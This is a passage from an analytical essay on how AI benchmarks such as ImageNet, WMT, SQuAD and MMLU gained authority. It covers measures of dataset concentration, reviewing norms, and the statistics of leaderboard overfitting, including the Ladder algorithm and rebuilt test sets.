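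Li and Krishna attribute ImageNet's success to its goal, object recognition, which they call a "north star", a problem fundamental enough to guide a whole field. They argue that people needed to search their growing photo collections, and that the human brain has regions devoted to recognising objects. Denton and colleagues distrust this kind of language. They studied 15 texts, mostly papers and talks by ImageNet's creators, and argue that these present seeing as something everyone does in the same way. If that were true, it would hardly matter who chose the categories or checked the pictures. They also argue that as a dataset becomes routine, researchers stop noticing the choices behind it and treat it as neutral.

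The 24 models built on a withdrawn release illustrate that second argument well. The texts are weaker evidence about adoption, because they show how the creators justified ImageNet but not whether this persuaded anybody to use it. Some of the original vision clearly didn't persuade people. The WordNet hierarchy was central to the launch, yet Li and Deng report that few researchers used it, and that most still pretrained on the contest subset, about one million of the 15 million images.

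### WMT: an old exam without its examiners

WMT's organisers set a new test every year and have people judge the translations. For several years, though, the result that counted in research papers was a BLEU score on the 2014 English–German and English–French news tests, which have about 3,000 sentences each.

The main reason seems to be timing. In September 2014, a few months after that year's round, two groups published neural networks that translated whole sentences, and both tested them on the new English–French set. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), by Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google, reported 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a conventional system that assembled translations from stored phrases. The best conventional system had scored 37.0, but the result showed that a general-purpose network with hardly any built-in knowledge of language could come close. Everyone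 who wanted to improve on it needed a score on the same sentences.

Google and Facebook both did so with larger systems over the next three years. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) then introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, and compared it with earlier systems by listing their scores on the two 2014 test sets. The Transformer scored 28.4 on English–German, more than two points above the previous best. Showing this did not require rebuilding the rival systems, which would have taken a lot of work, or waiting for the next WMT round and its human judges.

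Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the other 2014 paper, says in Goldblum and colleagues' collection that researchers have been "quite lazy" about evaluation. Better methods exist, but few people adopt them because they are harder to build and run than BLEU or a count of right answers.

Teams that used WMT's data outside its official evaluation computed their own BLEU scores, which depend on details such as how a program splits text into words. Matt Post found in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) that common differences of this kind could change a score by as much as 1.8 points, nearly the size of the Transformer's lead. That lead was real enough, since most entrants in WMT's own 2018 round were using Transformers. But a smaller gain, such as half a point, could easily have come from differences in scoring.

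### SQuAD: a leaderboard race

SQuAD had a smoother start than ImageNet. Before 2016, reading comprehension datasets with questions written by people had only a few thousand of them. Much larger datasets existed, but a program had produced their questions, usually by deleting a name from a news summary and asking for the missing word. SQuAD had more than 100,000 questions written by crowdworkers, so it was big enough to train a neural network and still looked like a test of reading.

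SQuAD's creators also published the F1 score of a simple statistical model, 51.0 percent, as a baseline, next to their estimate of 86.8 percent for people. Newcomers could see that a better model was possible and roughly how far the baseline was from human performance. The paragraphs and answers for training and development were public, but Stanford kept the test set hidden. Teams uploaded their programs to a server, where the organisers ran them and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

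University groups and companies soon overtook one another, sometimes within weeks. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba reached exact-match scores of 82.65 and 82.44, just above the 82.30 listed for people, and both companies publicised the results as a milestone in reading. The publicity worked, whatever the merits of the comparison with people. News media around the world covered a difference of a few tenths of a point on a test that few readers had heard of.

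SQuAD's creators had a successor ready within months. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions, written by crowdworkers, that look answerable from the paragraph but aren't. Models now had to recognise when to give no answer. A strong system that scored 86 percent F1 on the old version scored 66 percent on the new one. The leaderboard and the hosts stayed the same, which made it easy to switch to the new version. The abstract of Google's paper introducing its language model BERT that October reported a score on the original SQuAD, and a 2019 revision added one for SQuAD 2.0.

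### MMLU: from research test to product launch

ImageNet, WMT and SQuAD each came with training data for one task. By 2020 companies were building language models that could attempt almost any task described in words, and a test of one skill measured little of what they could do. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the next benchmark to gain similar status. It had nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students had collected from freely available practice exams and similar sources. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading language model, answered 43.9 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

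MMLU had no contest, and anyone could download the test answers. Companies adopted it anyway. Its single percentage was easy to explain, since most people have sat exams. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a score of 86.4 percent. Nine months later, Google led the announcement of its Gemini models with 90.0 percent for the largest one. Because no organizer set the testing procedure, each company could choose its own. Google had let Gemini work through each question step by step, with 32 attempts, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler procedure with five worked examples. By Google's own figures, Gemini scored 83.7 percent under the simpler procedure, lower than GPT-4.

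According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, chief executives were by then reciting MMLU scores to shareholders. The benchmark was close to saturation. OpenAI's o1 models passed 90 percent in September 2024, a few months after the release of MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options.

Zachary Lipton, another contributor to Goldblum and colleagues' collection, says that for ten or fifteen years one benchmark "would summon hundreds of models" built specifically for it, whereas now each new general-purpose model is tested on hundreds of benchmarks. MMLU became a required line in a long results table, but hardly anyone set out to build an "MMLU model" the way teams had built SQuAD models.

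### Which explanations survive comparison

The table sets out how the four differed early in their careers.

| Benchmark | Early score | Who held the test answers | What drew others in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet challenge, 2010 | 28.2% top-5 error | The organisers | AlexNet's win in 2012 |
| WMT 2014, English–French | 37.0 BLEU | Anyone, after the contest | The first neural translation papers |
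| SQuAD, 2016 | 51.0% F1 | The organisers | A public race between laboratories |
| MMLU, 2020 | 43.9% accuracy | Anyone | Launches of general-purpose language models |

Reliable labels mattered more than size in making a dataset a successful benchmark. Tiny Images, from 2008, had 80 million pictures, over five times as many as ImageNet, but nobody had checked its labels, and Russakovsky and colleagues considered it less suitable for testing for that reason. A group that included Krizhevsky then hand-labelled 60,000 of those pictures in ten categories. This small set, CIFAR-10, became one of the most popular benchmarks in machine learning, with results in more than 15,000 papers by the Max Planck essay's count. Access mattered too. The Lotus Hill dataset had very detailed annotations for over 600,000 images and video frames, but its owners charged for it. ImageNet's size was still important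 because it made AlexNet possible, and no earlier set of checked labels was large enough for that.

Room for improvement can't be the whole explanation either, because researchers must also believe that a better method could achieve that improvement. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes a set of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service that was older than MNIST and a fair bit harder, yet MNIST became the standard. People can read practically all of MNIST's digits, but some of the postal ones are illegible, so a wrong answer on MNIST more clearly counted against the model.

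A cheap metric looks closer to a requirement, since all four had one. The WMT case is the most informative because the texts and the organisers were the same, and only the scoring differed. Researchers chose the free automatic score over the expensive human ranking for their papers. But a cheap metric does little to explain why some tests succeed and others fail. The UCI repository offers more than 600 datasets, and although nearly all of them are just as cheap to score, most have few users.

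The evidence on whether a benchmark needs a trusted host is mixed. WMT's 2014 sets and MMLU gained authority without one in practice. A host may matter more when similar datasets compete. NewsQA, which the Canadian company Maluuba released a few months after SQuAD, also had over 100,000 questions from crowdworkers and answers taken from the text. Maluuba reported that people outscored the best model by about 20 points, so models had plenty of room to improve. Yet NewsQA was never nearly as popular as SQuAD. The deciding reason could have been that it lacked a hidden test set with a busy public leaderboard, that it came out second, or that copyright in the CNN articles made it awkward to obtain.

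The ImageNet entry lists are about as good as historical evidence gets that a breakthrough attracts competitors to a benchmark. The data, the metric and the host were all in place in 2010, and participation then fell from 11 teams to four. It quadrupled in the year after AlexNet. Some growth would probably have come anyway, because graphics chips were getting cheaper and companies were hiring, but hardly that much in one year. The 2014 translation papers had a similar but smaller effect. SQuAD filled its leaderboard without any single result of this kind, so a benchmark can also attract competitors without a breakthrough. Hindsight also biases the comparison, because people remember the tests on which famous results happened to occur.

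Reuse in software came later in every case, so it can't be the original cause of the benchmarks' authority, but it does explain why benchmarks last. The Max Planck essay describes how a growing collection of tools made it easier to develop models on ImageNet, and timm's users were still relying on a 2011 release a decade later.

Others have since tried to repeat ImageNet's success. Li and Deng's slides show several imitations, including MusicNet for classical recordings, ShapeNet for three-dimensional models and SpaceNet for satellite images. Communications of the ACM's *Competition Makes Big Datasets the Winners* reports that research groups now release datasets together with competitions, hoping to draw attention to their field. Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook did this in 2021 with a dataset of simulated chemical catalysts. The makers of these imitations copied most of the traits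 on the list, and some of their datasets became standard within a specialty, but none became a test that people outside its field would recognise.

Such a list omits, among other things, work that leaves no trace in the finished dataset. In *Agreements 'in the wild'*, Engdahl observed a group from companies and universities as it built a benchmark of everyday activities. The members needed common standards for what counted as an activity and how to record and label it, and these took effect only after much informal negotiation and mutual support. The negotiation even affected the recordings, which were supposed to show unscripted life. Engdahl studied how one dataset was made, not how it was later received, so the case can't show that such work produces authority. But a group that has already had to agree on what to measure is an obvious source of a benchmark's first users.

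## Publication counts, surveys and reviewing rules

ImageNet, SQuAD and MMLU became unusually popular, so their histories are a poor guide to how much of the field's work is concentrated on a few benchmarks. Several groups have tried to measure this concentration, and two of the largest counts relied on Papers With Code, a website where anyone could add papers, datasets and benchmark results.

### How evenly researchers use datasets

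Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, downloaded the site's records in June 2021, covering 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers. They wanted to know how evenly the people working on one task, such as face recognition, spread their work over the available datasets. For this they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every dataset gets the same amount of use, and it approaches 1 as all the use goes to a single dataset. If $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average use, then

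$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose a task has four datasets and 20 papers, each using one dataset, and the counts are 12, 5, 2 and 1. The differences between the six pairs of counts are 7, 10, 11, 3, 4 and 1, which add up to 36. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 72. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 5 = 160, so G is 0.45. With only four datasets, G cannot exceed 0.75, even if all 20 papers use the same one. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by $n/(n-1)$, here 4/3, which gives 0.60.

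That is the median they found for 2020. For comparison, the World Bank's figure for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country on its list, is 0.63. Koch and colleagues' main analysis covered 133 task communities, leaving out the smaller ones, for which the measure is unreliable. After allowing for each community's size and age, they estimate that the Gini rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

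They describe this as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but the Gini can also rise when researchers release new datasets that hardly anyone uses, which is less worrying. Suppose the community in the example triples in size and the counts become 36, 15, 6 and 3. The Gini is still 0.60. If four researchers then each publish a new dataset that only one paper uses, the Gini rises to 0.74, even though the leading dataset's share of all uses falls from 60 to 56 percent. Koch and colleagues found the same trend with a second measure of evenness, but little-used new datasets affect that measure in the same way. Some of the rise may therefore come from these datasets.

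In the median community, 62.5 percent of the datasets were made for that community's own task. Yet in more than half of the communities, at least 57.8 percent of dataset use was of data made for another task. Such borrowing was especially common in computer vision, where the median was 71.9 percent. Only 7.49 percent of papers on image generation tested their models on data designed for that purpose. Borrowing can be harmless, if researchers add suitable new labels to old pictures, for example, but the records don't show whether a borrowed dataset was adapted in this way or used unchanged.

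Datasets from just twelve institutions also accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. When Koch and colleagues applied a looser definition of use, nine institutions accounted for more than half, with Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft at the top. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on its paper, so one very popular dataset could put a university on the list, as ImageNet presumably did for Princeton.

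Language research was less concentrated in some respects. The median community borrowed datasets only 27.4 percent of the time, and the Gini rose more slowly than elsewhere and, depending on the statistical model, may not have risen at all. The difference from other fields stopped being statistically significant once Koch and colleagues included the smaller communities. They suggest that text datasets may be easier to build, but leave the question open.

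All these figures depend on what volunteers and software had entered on the website. Koch and colleagues checked it against ten major conferences and found that it listed 58.9 percent of their papers from 2015 to 2020. The listed papers had received 89.3 percent of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. Coverage rose from 38.9 percent for 2015 to 68.8 percent for 2020, which makes trends between those years less certain than figures for a single year. The site's software also tended to count a dataset as used if a paper named it several times. Koch and colleagues removed cases where the paper and dataset had no task in common, but some datasets that were only mentioned are probably still counted as used.

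### Saturated tests and neglected ones

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same website to track 3,765 vision and language benchmarks over time. The website had results from only one or two dates for almost half of them. The most popular 10 percent of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90 percent, and the most popular 5 percent of vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95 percent.

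Where there was enough data to plot the record score over time, the curves took three shapes. The record kept climbing in 460 cases, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat for a while before jumping in 241. A curve that levels off looks the same whether models have reached the highest score the test allows, nobody knows how to do better, or researchers have lost interest.

Some benchmarks that look abandoned were probably still in use, because the website was missing many record results. Ott and colleagues read a sample of 365 papers and estimated that the website held about a third of all record results. Only 14 papers in the sample reported a record, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half.

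They also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did, which fits SQuAD's history. Only two of the popular datasets and three of the unpopular ones came from competitions, so holding a contest like ImageNet's did not guarantee popularity. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. These groups are small, and 13 of the 20 popular datasets had no leaderboard. Having a leaderboard may also only show that a dataset's makers had time and money to promote it.

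Saturation is also common among newer tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models and found 29 of them saturated. They compare the gap between the best model's score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best model's, $s_5$, with the random error to be expected in that gap, $SE$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

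The closer $S$ is to 1, the less the test can separate the leading models. A test can therefore have a high $S$ even when every model does badly on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation.

The count of 29 also depends heavily on how they estimate the error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Suppose the best model on such a test scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 89. Their formula gives 0.95, in the highest of their five bands of saturation. With the real number of questions, it would give 0.005, in the lowest band. When they used the real number on their own data, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from most to least saturated hardly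 changed. Their finding that older benchmarks are more saturated therefore depends less on this choice than the count of 29 does. They also report that keeping test data private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data.

### What papers count as success

A field can use many datasets and still rely on a single metric. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 papers comparing translation systems, all from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. The metric BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them. In 74.3 percent, BLEU was used without any other metric or human evaluation, compared with 82.1 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020.

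Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics in that decade and presented evidence that these agreed better with human judges than BLEU did. Of these metrics, 89 percent never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences, except in the papers that introduced them. BLEU's convenience can't fully explain this, because some of the new metrics were easier to use.

A better explanation is how authors compared systems. Before 2015 they rarely copied rival systems' scores from earlier papers, but in 2019 and 2020 nearly 40 percent of papers did so. Authors who copy scores have to use the same metric as the earlier papers. Meanwhile, the share of papers that tested whether a gain could be due to chance peaked at 65 percent in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Some reviewers also insisted on BLEU. Marie and colleagues quote one from 2017 who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported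 a different metric instead.

In machine learning more broadly, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied how researchers justify their work, using 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. According to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the team went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted which values each paper presented as desirable. Two people coded 40 percent of the papers, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

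Performance was the most common value. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives the figure from an early version of the study as 87 percent of papers. Such a high figure is not very surprising, because it would be odd to propose a method without mentioning how well it works. The sample may also overstate the emphasis on performance, since some papers become famous by setting a record. Authors also appeal to other values. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which built on Birhane's approach, lists ten values drawn from a sample of 100 abstracts, including simplicity, theoretical understanding, fairness and usability.

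### What reviewers ask for and what they believe

*Reviewing Advice*, written for the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), tells reviewers not to reject papers "just because their results are not better than state-of-the-art", and not to accept papers merely because their results are better. The advice was a response to earlier conferences, where some reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short of the record.

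Reviewers work unpaid and often in a hurry, and comparing two scores is much quicker than judging whether an unusual idea is important, which can take days. Criticising papers for not reaching the state of the art (SOTA) has remained a recognised problem since the 2021 advice. Teaching material from the University of Edinburgh (2025) reproduces a chart of 15 kinds of "lazy thinking" in reviews, including "Not SOTA", "Missing Comparison" and "Extra Experiment". The last two can push authors towards the standard tests even if nobody asks them to set a record.

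Sometimes the request is reasonable. According to *Meta-Reviewing for ACL-ARR (EMNLP)*, a guide to assessing other people's reviews, a paper that presents a new language model but tests it only on five-year-old benchmarks "would probably not be taken seriously", because it could not support a claim to the state of the art. The guide adds that research has many other worthwhile aims, and that experiments only need to support what the paper claims.

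*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people working on natural language processing (NLP), conducted in May and June 2022. Respondents gave their own views on controversial questions and guessed how everyone else would answer. They greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed benchmarks were useful.

A norm can therefore survive without much support. An author adds a benchmark score to satisfy reviewers, and a reviewer who privately doubts the benchmark asks for the score anyway, assuming the field expects it. The survey covered opinions rather than actual reviews, so how often this happens is unknown. If it is common, publishing the survey's results should weaken the norm a little.

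### Why nobody moves first

Correcting these mistaken beliefs would not be enough, because a score is more useful when other models have scores on the same test. Suppose that the value of a test to a researcher is its quality plus five times the share of colleagues who use it. An old test has a quality of 1 and a new one has a quality of 3. While everyone else uses the old test, staying with it is worth 1 + 5 = 6 and switching is worth only 3. If everyone switched, each would get 8. With a share $p$ of colleagues already using the new test, switching pays only if

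$$3 + 5p > 1 + 5(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 0.3$$

Everyone would be better off with the new test, but nobody gains by switching to it until about a third of the field has. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Reviewers face much the same problem, because a reviewer who stops asking for the standard score has less evidence for judging the paper, and the other reviewers may still ask for it.

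The example uses invented numbers and leaves out an obvious way around the problem, which is to report results on both tests. Authors often do this when they can manage the extra work. A trusted organiser can also move everyone to a new test at once, as Stanford did when it put SQuAD 2.0 on the existing leaderboard. Nobody had that kind of control over the use of BLEU in research papers.

Koch and colleagues also suspect a rich-get-richer process, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Researchers gain credibility by competing on a well-known dataset, even if a less famous one would suit their question better, and each new paper makes the dataset better known. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, describe a similar process for methods. An established method comes with software, training recipes and settings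 tuned over years. The inventors of a very different method have to recreate much of this to get a comparable score.

A process like this can make one dataset dominate even if it is no better than the others. If two equally good datasets start with one paper each, and each new author picks one at random with odds that match their current shares of papers, the first dataset's long-run share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Half the time, then, one of the two ends up with at least three quarters of the papers. Real datasets differ in quality, and better ones presumably attract more users. But paper counts don't show how much of a dataset's popularity comes from quality and how much from this process, so popularity is weak evidence that a dataset is a good test.

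This arrangement may hurt users. In *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020), Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky compare what leaderboards reward with what people need from a language model. A typical leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone, but users also have to pay for computing power and wait for answers. If one model scores 91.0 and another scores 90.5 at a tenth of the running cost, the first ranks higher, but many users would be better off with the second. Developers also have less reason to build a cheaper model if it won't set a record, because they would get little credit for it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to also report measures such as model size, energy use and response time.

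Reporting several measures would let users weigh the trade-offs for themselves, but it would also lose some of what made benchmarks attractive. There may no longer be a single winner, and people can again disagree about which measure matters most.

### Benchmarks at product launches

Companies now introduce their most important models through blog posts and press releases. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release.

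The most popular benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, which appeared in 46.8 percent of the announcements. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, came next. Use then fell quickly, to 24.5 percent for the tenth most common benchmark and 16.0 percent for the fifteenth.

No benchmark is as dominant among these companies as BLEU was among translation researchers. The field would probably still look concentrated by the Gini coefficient, because so many of the 231 benchmarks have a single user. But a customer comparing two models will often find that their makers reported different tests. Companies may also describe the same test differently. Only 53.7 percent of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under headings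 such as reasoning.

Companies also make more of the tests themselves. For benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3 percent of authors worked in industry and 33.0 percent at universities. For all the benchmarks in the collection, including older ones, the figures were 43.9 and 39.0 percent. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had helped to create, whereas the referee in DARPA's contests did not compete.

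Criticism seems to have little effect on the use of a popular test. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, conflicted with published research. More than 60 percent of the launches that cited the exam came after this report. The exam was new in 2025, so its use would probably have grown in the second half of the year anyway, and nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without the criticism.

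Baack and colleagues covered a single year, so they can't say whether developers' choices used to be more uniform. They also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many models. An announcement presents the results a company wants the public to notice, which may cover only a small part of what it tested.

Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025, so researchers can no longer use it to extend the counts by Koch and Ott and their colleagues. Copies of the old records survive, but anyone who wants newer figures has to collect them from papers and company websites, as Baack and colleagues did by hand.

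### The argument over monoculture

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking has led to an epistemic monoculture, in which one method and one standard of success have displaced the others. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop can give excellent harvests but reduce biodiversity. In their view, deep learning became dominant because it benefited more than its rivals from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. Its dominance reduced work on other approaches, some of which were easier to explain or used less energy. They don't consider this a complete failure, because AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers let outsiders set the field's goals. They see that progress as a challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration to advance.

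Part of their evidence consists of estimates of how many papers deal with each method. Such figures are easy to misread in a field that grows this fast. If a method goes from 200 papers out of 1,000 to 400 out of 10,000, its share falls from 20 to 4 percent, although researchers are publishing twice as much about it. To show that deep learning crowded out a rival, it helps to know whether the number of papers on the rival also fell, and whether researchers left it because it scored badly on benchmarks or because they had concluded that it didn't work.

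Lotfi and colleagues are more worried about ideas whose value nobody can see yet. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it refers to a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Small jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals, for instance, became part of the middle ear. In AI, engineers designed graphics chips to draw images quickly, and these chips later made it practical to train large neural networks. An idea can only find a second use if somebody keeps working on it until then, and Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks make that harder because work that doesn't improve a score gets little support.

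One reply is that neural networks were themselves unpopular until AlexNet clearly won a shared benchmark test in 2012. Without that test, sceptics could have gone on ignoring them.

Lotfi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In their account, benchmarks favor an idea once it can win on them, but do nothing to help it reach that point. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to them. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them. Similarly, researchers had tried neural methods for translation by 1997, but conventional statistical systems kept winning until about 2014.

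Both readings fit the facts because they concern different stages of a method's development. The ImageNet result is good evidence that a shared test can overturn a consensus, but little evidence of how many other ideas were abandoned before they became competitive. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe those losses, and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but doesn't show how much to keep or that benchmarks are the main threat to it. Lotfi and colleagues also attribute the narrowing to computing costs, the influence of industry and the fact that some methods work better.

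One of their examples suggests that the system is more tolerant than they fear. A 2014 paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper explicitly made no claim to beat existing methods. A reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

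The ImageNet precedent may be less reassuring today than it was in 2012, however. Three people at a university built AlexNet. If a newcomer now needs enormous computing power to get a competitive score on the tests that matter, an open benchmark is less open than it was, and researchers with an unpopular method need a rich sponsor before they can show that it works.

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that past success with benchmarks is a poor guide to research on safety. There is a right answer to whether a photograph contains a bird, whatever the developer's values, but people disagree about what makes a system interpretable or aligned with human values. A safety score may therefore reflect whichever definition became popular first. Researchers have reason to be careful with safety benchmarks but not to abandon them, since a safety method is hard to improve if they can't measure whether it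 works. Lotfi and colleagues accept that better measures are necessary.

Their proposals are fairly modest. A conference could rank papers separately by novelty and by benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. When several papers are about equally good, it could choose among them partly by lottery, so that reviewers' shared preferences don't always favour the same kind of work. They also want time limits on funding for unconventional projects, so that unproductive research isn't funded indefinitely.

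They credit the translation community with preserving the ideas behind the attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input and later became the basis of the Transformer. They think this happened because translation researchers had their own problems and standards. But nearly all the translation papers that Marie and colleagues examined reported the same metric. Variety between fields may therefore matter more for new ideas than variety in the tests within each field.

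## Statistical theory and rebuilt test sets

Adaptive reuse, in which earlier results on a test influence the design of new models, is hard to avoid when a field relies on a few benchmarks. Researchers can check whether it has led to overfitting by building a second test in the same way and running the same models on it. Several groups have done so and found much less overfitting than theory allows.

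### The guarantee for models fixed in advance

Let $R(f)$ again be a model's true error rate and $\hat{R}(f)$ its error rate on $n$ randomly drawn test items. If nobody used the test to choose the model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a misleading score:

$$P\big(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Now suppose there are $k$ models, all fixed before anyone looks at the test. The chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the sum of the $k$ separate chances, so it is at most $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin that covers all $k$ models with probability at least $1-\delta$:

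$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test items, 1,000 models and a 5 percent risk, $2k/\delta$ is 40,000, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, so there is a 95 percent probability that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of the truth. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, from 1.4 points for one model to 3.0 for a million, because only the logarithm of that number enters the formula.

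### What adaptive reuse could cost

Researchers who keep reusing a test choose later models after seeing earlier scores. Different scores might have led them to different models, so the sum has to include every model they might have tested. A score on $n$ items can take $n+1$ values, so $k$ rounds of testing can branch into about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible models. With that number in place of $k$, the margin in the example grows from 2.3 to 68 points, too wide to be useful.

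A useless guarantee doesn't prove that scores can actually go wrong. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that they can, using a competitor who knows nothing about the subject. The test consists of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and the competitor proceeds as follows:

1. Submit $k$ answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin.
2. Keep the sheets that got at least half the answers right.
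3. Answer each question with the majority vote of those sheets.

Each remaining sheet did slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote combines these chance gains. The final sheet beats 50 percent by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ is the number of questions, although the competitor would still get only half of any new questions right. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.32, or 32 percentage points.

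That figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it leaves out a constant. For this attack the constant is roughly 0.22, so the final sheet would score about 57 percent. That seven-point gain is still three times the margin for fixed models, and it doubles whenever the number of submissions quadruples.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, reveals less about scores. It posts a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is one point and a team's best accuracy is 80. A new model that gets 80.6 leaves the posted score at 80, and one that gets 81.3 raises it to 81. The team can no longer tell which of its random sheets scored slightly higher by luck.

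The algorithm also allows far fewer possible histories, because a score between 0 and 100 can rise by a full point at most 100 times. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the posted best score grows no faster than $(\ln k / n)^{1/3}$, again up to a constant factor. In the example, this expression is about 9 points, and a million submissions would raise it only to 11. By contrast, $\sqrt{k/n}$ reaches 100 points after 10,000 submissions.

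They also ran the coin-toss attack on 4,000 simulated answers. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, quickly became badly inflated, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. When they rescored a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. The protection therefore had little downside, though this competition had shown hardly any overfitting to begin with.

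The guarantee assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. By that rule, a team with 30 accounts, as Baidu had on the ImageNet server, would require 30 times as much test data.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of the two most heavily used image benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection behind the original. Two team members labelled them, a job paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers checked these using nearly the same instructions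 as before, and the team selected 10,000 for the new test set. They compared this set with ImageNet's public validation images, which most researchers had used as their test set.

Then they ran published models from a decade of research on both versions. Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results (top-1 accuracy for ImageNet).

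| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, a 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
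| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
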